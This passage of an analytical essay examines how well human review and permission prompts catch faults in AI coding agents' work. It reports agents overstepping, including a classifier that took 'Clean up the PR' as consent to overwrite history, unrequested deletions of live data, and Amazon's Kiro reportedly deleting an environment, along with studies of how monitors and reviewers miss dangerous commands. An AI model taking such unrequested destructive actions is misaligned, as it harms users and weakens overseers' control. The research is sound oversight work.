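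Restoring the sites took up to 14 days, although no customer lost more than five minutes of data. The accident affected 775 of more than 200,000 customers, or just under 0.4%. Measured by customers instead of traffic, the harm was equivalent to an outage of the whole service lasting between 15 and 78 minutes, depending on how quickly most of the affected customers got their sites back. Few customers were affected, but recovery was so slow that even the low figure is about twice December's seven minutes.

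Staging could still have limited the loss to 30 sites if Atlassian had deleted another batch of 30 from the new list and then paused, and the company already knew how to restore sites one at a time. It chose a more general remedy, soft deletion, which keeps deleted data for a while so that staff can restore it. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) announced a delay before site deletions and reported that it had cut the number of services able to delete anything. With such a delay, staff can reverse a deletion like any ordinary change, so approval no longer has to catch every mistake.

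### More changes for the same reviewers

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer rose 51% in a year. If the other terms in the formula stay the same, 51% more changes means 51% more harm. To keep harm constant, reviewers who miss 50% of faults would have to miss only about 33% (50 ÷ 1.51). If each half-hour of review catches half of the remaining faults, a review would take 48 minutes instead of 30. With more changes and longer reviews, total reviewing time would be 2.4 times what it was.

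If the company doesn't add reviewers, changes have to wait. A reviewer who spends five hours a day on half-hour reviews can handle 10 changes a day. If changes arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed, the mean time in days from submission to decision is 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals). This is a special case of the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo use in their model. At 6.5 arrivals a day, the time to a decision averages 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.29 days. If arrivals rise 51%, to 9.815 a day, it averages 1 ÷ 0.185 = 5.4 days.

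The reviewer can still just keep up, but has almost no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy spell. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it would be about 2.8 days if every review took the same time, and a queue this close to capacity takes months to settle at its average. With slightly more growth, the backlog would keep increasing and there would be no average.

The reviewer could also read faster. The table compares the possibilities, using the same assumed link between time and catch rate.

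| Situation | Minutes per review | Catch rate | Mean time to a decision | Harm compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 30 | 50% | 0.29 days | 1 |
| After it, keeping harm level | 48 | 67% | Grows without limit | 1 |
| After it, reviewing as before | 30 | 50% | 5.4 days | 1.51 |
| After it, keeping the old delay | 22.5 | 41% | 0.29 days | 1.79 |

If the same reviewer handles the larger volume, no row in the table keeps both delay and harm at their old levels. To keep them there, the company can pay for more reviewing or accept fewer changes. Requiring a person to read every line leads to fewer changes because, as *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out, it limits the output of AI agents to what human reviewers can handle.

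Many teams probably end up in the last row, because developers notice a five-day wait at once but do not notice a lower catch rate until something breaks. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can happen even when reviewers are not lazy. In their model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance of an error, and examines the draft only if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the harm from an escaped error. A longer queue raises the threshold because each minute spent on a draft delays everyone who is waiting. In one numerical example, making risky drafts more common raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of an error went through unexamined. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of real reviewers.

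Faster reading may save less time than it seems to, because the same people may have to repair the errors they miss. In another of their examples, a half-hour review leaves a 15% chance that an error escapes, and repairs raise the average human time per task from 0.5 to 0.85 hours.

### How review and staging combine

Because the terms of the formula multiply, improving one does not reduce the proportional benefit of improving the other. With a 50% catch rate and no staging, each faulty change like December's causes an average loss of 3.5 minutes of traffic. Raising the catch rate to 90% divides that loss by five. A staged release that reveals 80% of faults also divides it by about five. Doing both reduces the loss to 0.14 minutes, roughly 25 times less.

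In absolute terms, better review saves 2.8 minutes per faulty change without staged release but only 0.56 minutes with it, and it takes reviewers the same number of hours either way. A company with neither control would therefore usually do better to build staged release first, at least for changes it can undo.

Multiplying also assumes that the faults reviewers miss are unrelated to the faults health checks miss. If a reviewer catches 50% of faults and the first rollout stage exposes 80%, then 10% escape both under that assumption. If the first stage would have exposed everything the reviewer catches, 20% escape both, and review does nothing to prevent the worst outcomes. If the reviewer catches every fault that the first stage would miss, none escape. Ten minutes spent asking what a change could delete, or which of its code will not run during the rollout, may therefore be more useful than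 an hour spent looking for crashes that would appear within minutes on the first 1% of machines.

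## An experiment on whether people catch dangerous commands

The calculations so far assumed that a reviewer catches half of all faults. A large experiment found a much lower figure for the narrowest kind of approval, that of a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor that had recruited the testers recorded whether they approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured.

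Testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
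| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the person to the classifier would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. That is about one extra catch per 175 sessions, and it would have required a person to answer every prompt in every session.

The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If people and the classifier missed commands for unrelated reasons, the testers would have blocked about 13.6% of the 116, or 16. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to catch too. Multiplying the two miss rates, as the earlier calculations did for review and staging, would have overstated the benefit of the second check.

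Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the misses, because testers who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still have missed about 83%. Some of the decline may also reflect a change in which testers were being measured, since people who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

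Effort may be another reason for the misses. Approving takes one keystroke, but refusing means working out what the agent should do instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

### Small frequent questions and large rare ones

Anthropic found that, in everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's command prompts but reject 39% of its plans. A plan usually describes a whole task in ordinary language, while command prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. The difference suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

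Rejection rates are weak evidence of this, though, since a user may reject a sound plan to add a requirement or because another design seems neater. Anthropic planted its dangerous requests only in command prompts, so the catch rate for plans is unknown.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. For a second group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven oversteps, for people to review. That group blocked 53.9% of the oversteps.

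A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, because they mostly chose "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Some of these approvals probably reflected preference rather than inattention. For example, most participants in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which no one had requested but many travellers would welcome. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show much fatigue.

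Asking users too few questions can also be a problem. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results concern speed and preference, not how many faults people caught, but they suggest that a single approval at the end is not ideal.

Many Claude Code users have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Often the rule allows any Python program, which is nearly as permissive as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or contact other machines. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts bypassed, so users cannot catch a dangerous command at the prompt,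 though some may still be watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust the classifier. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Its account of the experiment doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless ones that the testers and the classifier blocked. That number matters because a checker that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

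Earlier figures from Anthropic partly fill the gap. In March, the company reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite a branch's history. After later improvements, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The 11% it missed in the August experiment falls between these two miss rates.

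In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier beats constant approval but stresses the 11% that it misses. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks hidden in content that the agent reads. The chart he reproduces describes the participants as "paid developers", while the article's text calls them testers. Their background matters because a person who can't read a shell command is unlikely to notice that it is dangerous.

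The testers were not working on their own systems, and nothing real was at stake. Someone who believes a machine is disposable may reasonably approve a command that would wipe it. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger. The study also put everyone in manual mode, whereas people who choose to keep prompts on in their own work may be the ones who read them.

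Approving a command also differs from reviewing a deployment, so we can't assume the 13.6% figure applies there. The tester judged one line in the middle of other work, with more prompts to come, whereas a pull request reviewer sees more and can take half an hour. But the reviewer's problem is harder, because the decisive facts in the 2025 outages lay outside the change, while the planted commands were visibly dangerous.

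Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment does not contradict this advice, because it measured how people handle a stream of routine prompts, not a rare request they know to be important. It also does not show that careful review of such requests works well.

The company's second comparison uses real sessions, so the stakes are not artificial, but it has a selection problem because it includes only sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each of these sessions, which were from May and June 2026, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

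These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the system flagged all 24. If it flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The system might flag more auto-mode sessions if, for instance, it also flags sessions in which the classifier blocked something. Users also choose their mode, and those who work on live databases may be more likely to keep manual approval on.

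### Planted faults in AI-written code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested people on code, which is closer to what a pull request contains. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each used an agent to write code for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the code had a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 recorded cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

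In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but in 23 they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One planted fault made a billing function ignore refunds. Testing an approved charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero but wouldn't have been. Testing a cancelled charge would not have exposed it. Participants produced evidence of a planted fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

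Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the earlier assumption that longer review catches more, but some of the extra time went to repairing the fault after finding it. Attention may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people were in the second group.

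In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

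More relevant information can help people catch forbidden requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user allows an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor an ordinary-looking file that it built from raw invoice rows. With a conventional prompt, participants refused 45% of the forbidden requests. A display with the exact action, the user's restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps raised this to 67.5%. Presenting the same facts as a short statement of the consequence raised it to 75.8%, though that last gain could be due to chance.

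However, the statement of consequence raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds, and participants refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. Other aids have helped less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found.

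| Experiment | What people judged | Share that was faulty | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One planted prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code an agent wrote for them | 2 tasks in 6, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% |
| Kaufman and colleagues | AI-written assertions | Half | 49% |
| Yan | Plainly described actions, all needing approval | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
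| Hossain and colleagues | Requests from an agent | Half | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

The catch rate was lowest in the experiment where faults were rarest. In the other four, at least a third of the items were faulty, so participants soon had reason to expect faults. A working reviewer may see dozens of sound changes for each bad one. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity lowered the catch rate, but if it did, the 50% catch rate assumed in the earlier calculations is probably too high for routine approvals.

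It was also unclear whether reviewers read an agent's work with more suspicion than a colleague's. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the falsely labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but their eye movements didn't show that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers didn't score how many faults the practitioners found.

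None of these experiments tested people on systems they knew well, and familiarity may make a considerable difference. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked current maintainers of software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed automated grading, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have declined to merge many of them. Maintainers can decline a change over its style as well as its faults, so this result doesn't measure how often they catch faults, but it shows that people who know a project object to some changes that pass its tests.

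## Review records and surveys as AI output grows

The people in those experiments judged a fixed set of items, whereas reviewers at work have a queue, which has grown quickly at Meta. Adams and colleagues report that the average change merged by a person contained 105.9% more lines than a year earlier. Changes per developer rose 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

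The earlier arithmetic used only the 51%, which gave a reviewer about one and a half times as much work. If both averages describe the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines (2.059 × 1.51), and a reviewer who reads every line at the old speed would have about three times as much work. Adams and colleagues use these figures to explain why Meta built an automated review system, so they had a reason to stress the backlog, but the growth in volume is a count from the company's records.

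### Four hundred repeat reviewers

On GitHub, anyone can see who approved a change to a public project and what they wrote. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used such records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months ending in July 2025. The records come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests that several other studies also use.

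The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict, so the low approval rate doesn't mean reviewers turned down most of what they saw.

The rise was uneven, and much of it came in the last two tenths. The increase between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

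Reviewers also wrote less. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and the words in them fell from 18.6 to 13.5 per review. Yet the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early reviews to 13.5 hours in the late ones. Yu and colleagues suspect that pull requests waited longer in the queue and that reviewers then spent less time reading them. Their data include waiting time but not reading time, so they can't confirm that reviewers read for less time.

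Some of the rise in approvals could come from how the rate is calculated. A pull request approved after two rounds of comments contributes one approval in three reviews. A later one approved after a single round contributes one in two, although each was approved only once. Fewer rounds could mean that the agent's first attempt was better or that the reviewer asked for less.

To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, 30.7% of reviews of agents' changes were approvals, compared with 37.8% for people's changes. By June, the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human-written changes.

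General leniency therefore can't explain the trend. However, this compares group averages, and too few people had reviewed enough changes in both parts of the period to repeat the comparison for individual reviewers. Agents may also have taken over the easier work and left people with the harder changes, which would raise one rate and lower the other even if no reviewer behaved differently. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because a change's size doesn't always reflect how hard it is to judge.

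### Habituation or justified trust

The pattern has two main possible explanations. People who have seen many harmless changes may stop looking closely, which is habituation. Or their trust may be justified, and they give agents' code only the attention it needs because they have learned that it is usually sound or because it has improved. Workload could add to either, since a reviewer with a long queue may approve changes just to clear it.

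Yu and colleagues favour habituation over trust as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because of how the number of comments changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that if trust were the cause, people would approve more but inspect just as closely.

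This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments depends on the quality of the code as well as the care of the reviewer. If agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. All four of the agents that the researchers analysed separately received updates during 2025. The researchers did not measure code quality, so they cannot tell whether reviewers became less careful or the code got better.

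The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. They fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers and found that experience predicted approval while the date hardly did. If better code from the agents were the cause, approval should depend on the date, so this result suggests that the reviewers changed. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

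Another study of the AIDev collection, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), estimated each agent's 90-day revert rate, the share of merged changes that someone later undid. The rate, a rough measure of quality, was 11.5% for human-written changes. The table shows the agents' rates beside the shifts in approval that Yu and colleagues found.

| Agent | Change in approval rate, early to late reviews | Reviewers behind that figure | Revert rate |
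|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | +9.1 points | 241 | 12.5% |
| Devin | +3.8 points | 95 | 14.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | +1.8 points | 51 | 6.1% |
| Cursor | −1.4 points | 18 | 11.4% |

Approval rose most for Copilot, whose changes were reverted about as often as people's. If trust had followed quality, approval should have risen most for Codex. This is mild evidence that the added trust wasn't justified, but Codex had few repeat reviewers, and its true change in approval could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to +10 points. Copilot's revert rate is also a single figure for the whole period, so it can't show whether Copilot's code improved during that time.

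The revert rates are approximate. Kraishan looked for commits whose messages suggested a revert and that touched the file a pull request had changed most. The count may include reverts of other changes to that file, and it misses faulty code that someone rewrote without calling it a revert. People also choose which agent to use for each task, so an agent's low rate may partly reflect easier work.

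Another possible measure is how long merged code survives. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines from 215 AIDev projects and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than human-written code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method of analysis. The Copilot result gives some support to its reviewers' growing trust, but a line can also survive because no one has noticed its faults. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents for known kinds of problem and reports that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of quality.

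On these measures, Copilot's changes were about as good as people's in 2025. That would justify similar approval rates, but it doesn't obviously justify approving agents' changes at a rate ten points higher than people's, as reviewers did by June.

### Fewer comments, but no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) links changes in review to later quality, using records of 196,212 pull requests at a private, mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

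Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Most of that drop was in reviews with written comments, which fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of pull requests.

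The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while roughly doubling the number of approvals without comments. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and given little of it to the extra changes. However, a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. AI reviewers, which covered 19% of pull requests at first and 84% later, may also have already made the comments a person would have written.

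Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss outages, undiscovered defects, and code that becomes harder to maintain.

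With 3.1 times as many pull requests, a constant revert share still means about 3.1 times as many reverts, and the number of people who repair those faults has not tripled.

Human comments became about half as common, with no visible rise in the share of bad changes. Perhaps the comments people stopped making would have prevented few faults of the kind that lead to a revert. Automated review may have caught those faults instead, or the code may have improved. All of this changed during the same months, so the records can't separate the causes.

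Reviewers at the company examined AI-authored changes at least as closely as others. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Human review became thinner across the company, whereas in the public projects the difference in review between agents' and people's work grew.

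Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a more reassuring trend on GitHub. More than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the figure had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written changes. They describe this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but both findings can be true because a project can start requiring human review of every agent's change and reviewers can still approve each one quickly.

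Their result also depends on whether the developer who starts an agent counts as the author of its work or as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the work. Agents' work gets less independent review than people's if the developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

### What reviewers say about their own work

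Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. The researchers described eight kinds of change and told respondents to assume that the automated tests had passed. They asked how likely respondents were to accept each change without requesting more explanation, first when a person had written it and then when an AI had. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

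| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |

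The gap is largest for restructuring. Passing tests are weak evidence that such a change has no hidden side effects, so the reviewer must rely partly on the author's word that behaviour is unchanged. For security code and complex features, few respondents would accept anyone's change without an explanation, so the gap could only be small.

The survey design probably exaggerates the differences. The question about AI always came second, which invited a contrast, and its wording emphasized human explanation more. Rahman, Alam and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship. They also recruited largely from public projects, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer.

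*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, but of only one company. After interviewing 24 developers with heavy review loads, the researchers emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on code and received 2,590 usable responses (9%). They asked respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding to compare their reviewing then and now.

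Of those respondents, 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% that it had become easier. Some 47% said they now more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often. Reviewing also left 56% feeling more drained than before. But more than twice as many respondents said that missing context in pull request descriptions had become rarer as said it had become more common.

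Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used AI review tools or saw their comments, and none was associated with less trouble keeping up with reviews. People who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more trouble than people who didn't. But those with the longest queues have the most reason to try the tools, and 68% of respondents said that AI had made their reviews faster, so these results don't show that the tools are useless. Reviewers who work faster can still fall behind if changes also arrive faster.

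Agarwal and colleagues looked for explanations in what practitioners write. They drew a random sample of 3,100 documents from 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. A language model labelled the claims in each document, and the researchers used the labels to build a theory of cause and effect. In these accounts, a heavier load leads people to skim, and long hours of reviewing make them less willing to do it well. Agents' code also tends to look tidy, and one writer said that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard".

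Another common complaint is that the intent behind a change is lost. A colleague who wrote a change can explain why they chose that approach. When no person made that choice, the reviewer has to work out what the code is for before judging whether it is right, which takes longer and can fail even when the reviewer tries hard. Practitioners also describe a vicious circle in which people who skim changes understand the system less well and so review later changes worse. That would make it even harder to judge how a change will interact with the deployed state.

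These accounts suggest how review might decline, but they don't show how often it does. The sample includes marketing by companies that sell review tools, and probably some AI-written text. Some writers describe the opposite, saying they read every line because they distrust AI.

### Why stated caution and recorded approvals differ

Reviewers say they hold agents to a stricter standard than they hold people, yet by mid-2025 the reviewers in the public records were approving agents' changes more readily. Part of the difference comes from what each source measures. The survey question was about accepting a change without further explanation, whereas the records include every approval, even those given after the reviewer asked questions and got good answers. A reviewer who always questioned agents could therefore look strict in the survey and lenient in the records. But that reviewer would also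 write more comments, and Yu and colleagues found fewer comments.

Approval rates also depend on the mix of changes. The survey gave equal space to eight kinds of change, but a real review queue may hold mostly documentation, tests and cleanup, which most respondents would accept from an AI. A reviewer could approve nearly all of those and still be strict about security code.

It also takes no time to claim caution in a questionnaire, but at work each extra question delays the reviewer's own tasks and everyone else in the queue. Many respondents told Newman and colleagues that they fell short of their own standards more often, which suggests that reviewers still hold those standards but lack the time to apply them. When asked about their habits, reviewers may then describe how they think they should review instead of how they do.

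Respondents may also want to appear fair or careful. In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, only 12.6% said they would close a newcomer's suspected low-effort pull request because it looked like unedited AI output, yet closing pull requests is the most common countermeasure in projects' written AI policies. Comparing each person's answers with their approvals would be a better test, but the survey was anonymous.

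Lack of time seems the most likely main cause, because reviewers report it themselves and their workload grew wherever researchers measured it. Habituation may also contribute, since testers in the permission-prompt experiment caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session even without a backlog.

### What review achieved before coding agents

The effect of a decline in review depends on what review was achieving. Much of the research on this question predates coding agents and concerns code written by people. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft. Developers and managers said the main purpose of review was to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviewers more often suggested improvements to code that already worked, and reviews also spread knowledge of the code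 through the team.

The newer survey by Newman and colleagues, which Bird co-wrote, suggests that some of those other benefits are shrinking. Among respondents who could compare, 62% said that review now felt less like a chance to mentor, and 19% disagreed. Half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to program. They were split on whether it still helped them understand the codebase. 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. That shift could help reviewers catch the faults behind global outages, which came from how parts of a system fit together, but the survey didn't measure whether they caught more of them.

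McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2016) studied open-source projects and linked review to defects found after release. Rahman, Alam and colleagues summarise the study as finding that quality was associated with the share of changes reviewed, how actively reviewers took part, and their expertise. This is the best-known evidence that review prevents defects, but it is a correlation. A well-run team may both review more and write better code, and reviewers may pay less attention to parts of a project that were already neglected.

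The distinction between reviewing a change and actively participating in the review matters more now. A silent approval counts as a review in the statistics but adds no discussion. At the company that He and colleagues studied, discussion fell sharply without a rise in the revert share. This finding and the 2016 result can both hold because the two studies measured different outcomes. A defect reported after release may lead to a repair months later and never to a revert. The company had also added automated review.

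In DORA's 2019 survey, organisations that required formal approval from a board or senior manager outside the team tended to deliver software more slowly and had no fewer failures. The survey can't prove that the approvals were useless, since organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to require them.

Some reviewers now want more outside approval for AI-authored changes. When Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked what rule a team should adopt, reviewers proposed sending risky changes to a specialist or to someone else with authority over the area, such as the owner of the login system, in about 15% of the usable answers. An owner who knows that system is more likely to spot a bad interaction than a board member who sees only a summary, so DORA's result may not apply to such a rule.

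## Incidents involving AI-assisted changes, and Amazon's sign-off rule

Some survey respondents wanted a specialist to approve risky changes. Amazon reportedly adopted a similar rule in March 2026, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any change they made with AI's help. Amazon denies introducing such a rule and disputes much of what the press has reported about the incidents said to have prompted it.

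### The deleted environment of December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, was disrupted in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times, as summarised by the technology news site GeekWire, cited four people familiar with the matter who said the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Kiro's plan was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran.

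Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. Someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions a person or program acts under, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The fault affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't address the reported 13 hours or the deletion.

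A spokesperson told The Stack, another technology news site, that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". A senior employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let the agent resolve the problem without intervening. Both statements could be true. The engineer may have switched off Kiro's requests, so that nobody approved the deletion, or may have approved it when Kiro asked. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

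Calling the deletion "user error" doesn't establish whether the agent contributed. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whether Kiro or a person had chosen it, which supports Amazon's account. But if the employees' account is right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and an engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair first.

The Financial Times also reported that AI tools had disrupted AWS at least twice. Amazon called the claim about a second AWS event "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is therefore about which part of the company it affected.

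### The retail outages of March 2026

The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that Amazon's shopping site lost 120,000 orders on 2 March because of wrong delivery times at checkout, and another 6.3 million because of an outage on 5 March. The outage lasted nearly six hours, during which customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. Amazon attributed it to a faulty "software code deployment".

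The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail engineers discussed the incidents at their weekly operations meeting. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius". The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI that still lacked established safeguards. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion is hard to interpret because the reference may have been either embarrassing or unsupported.

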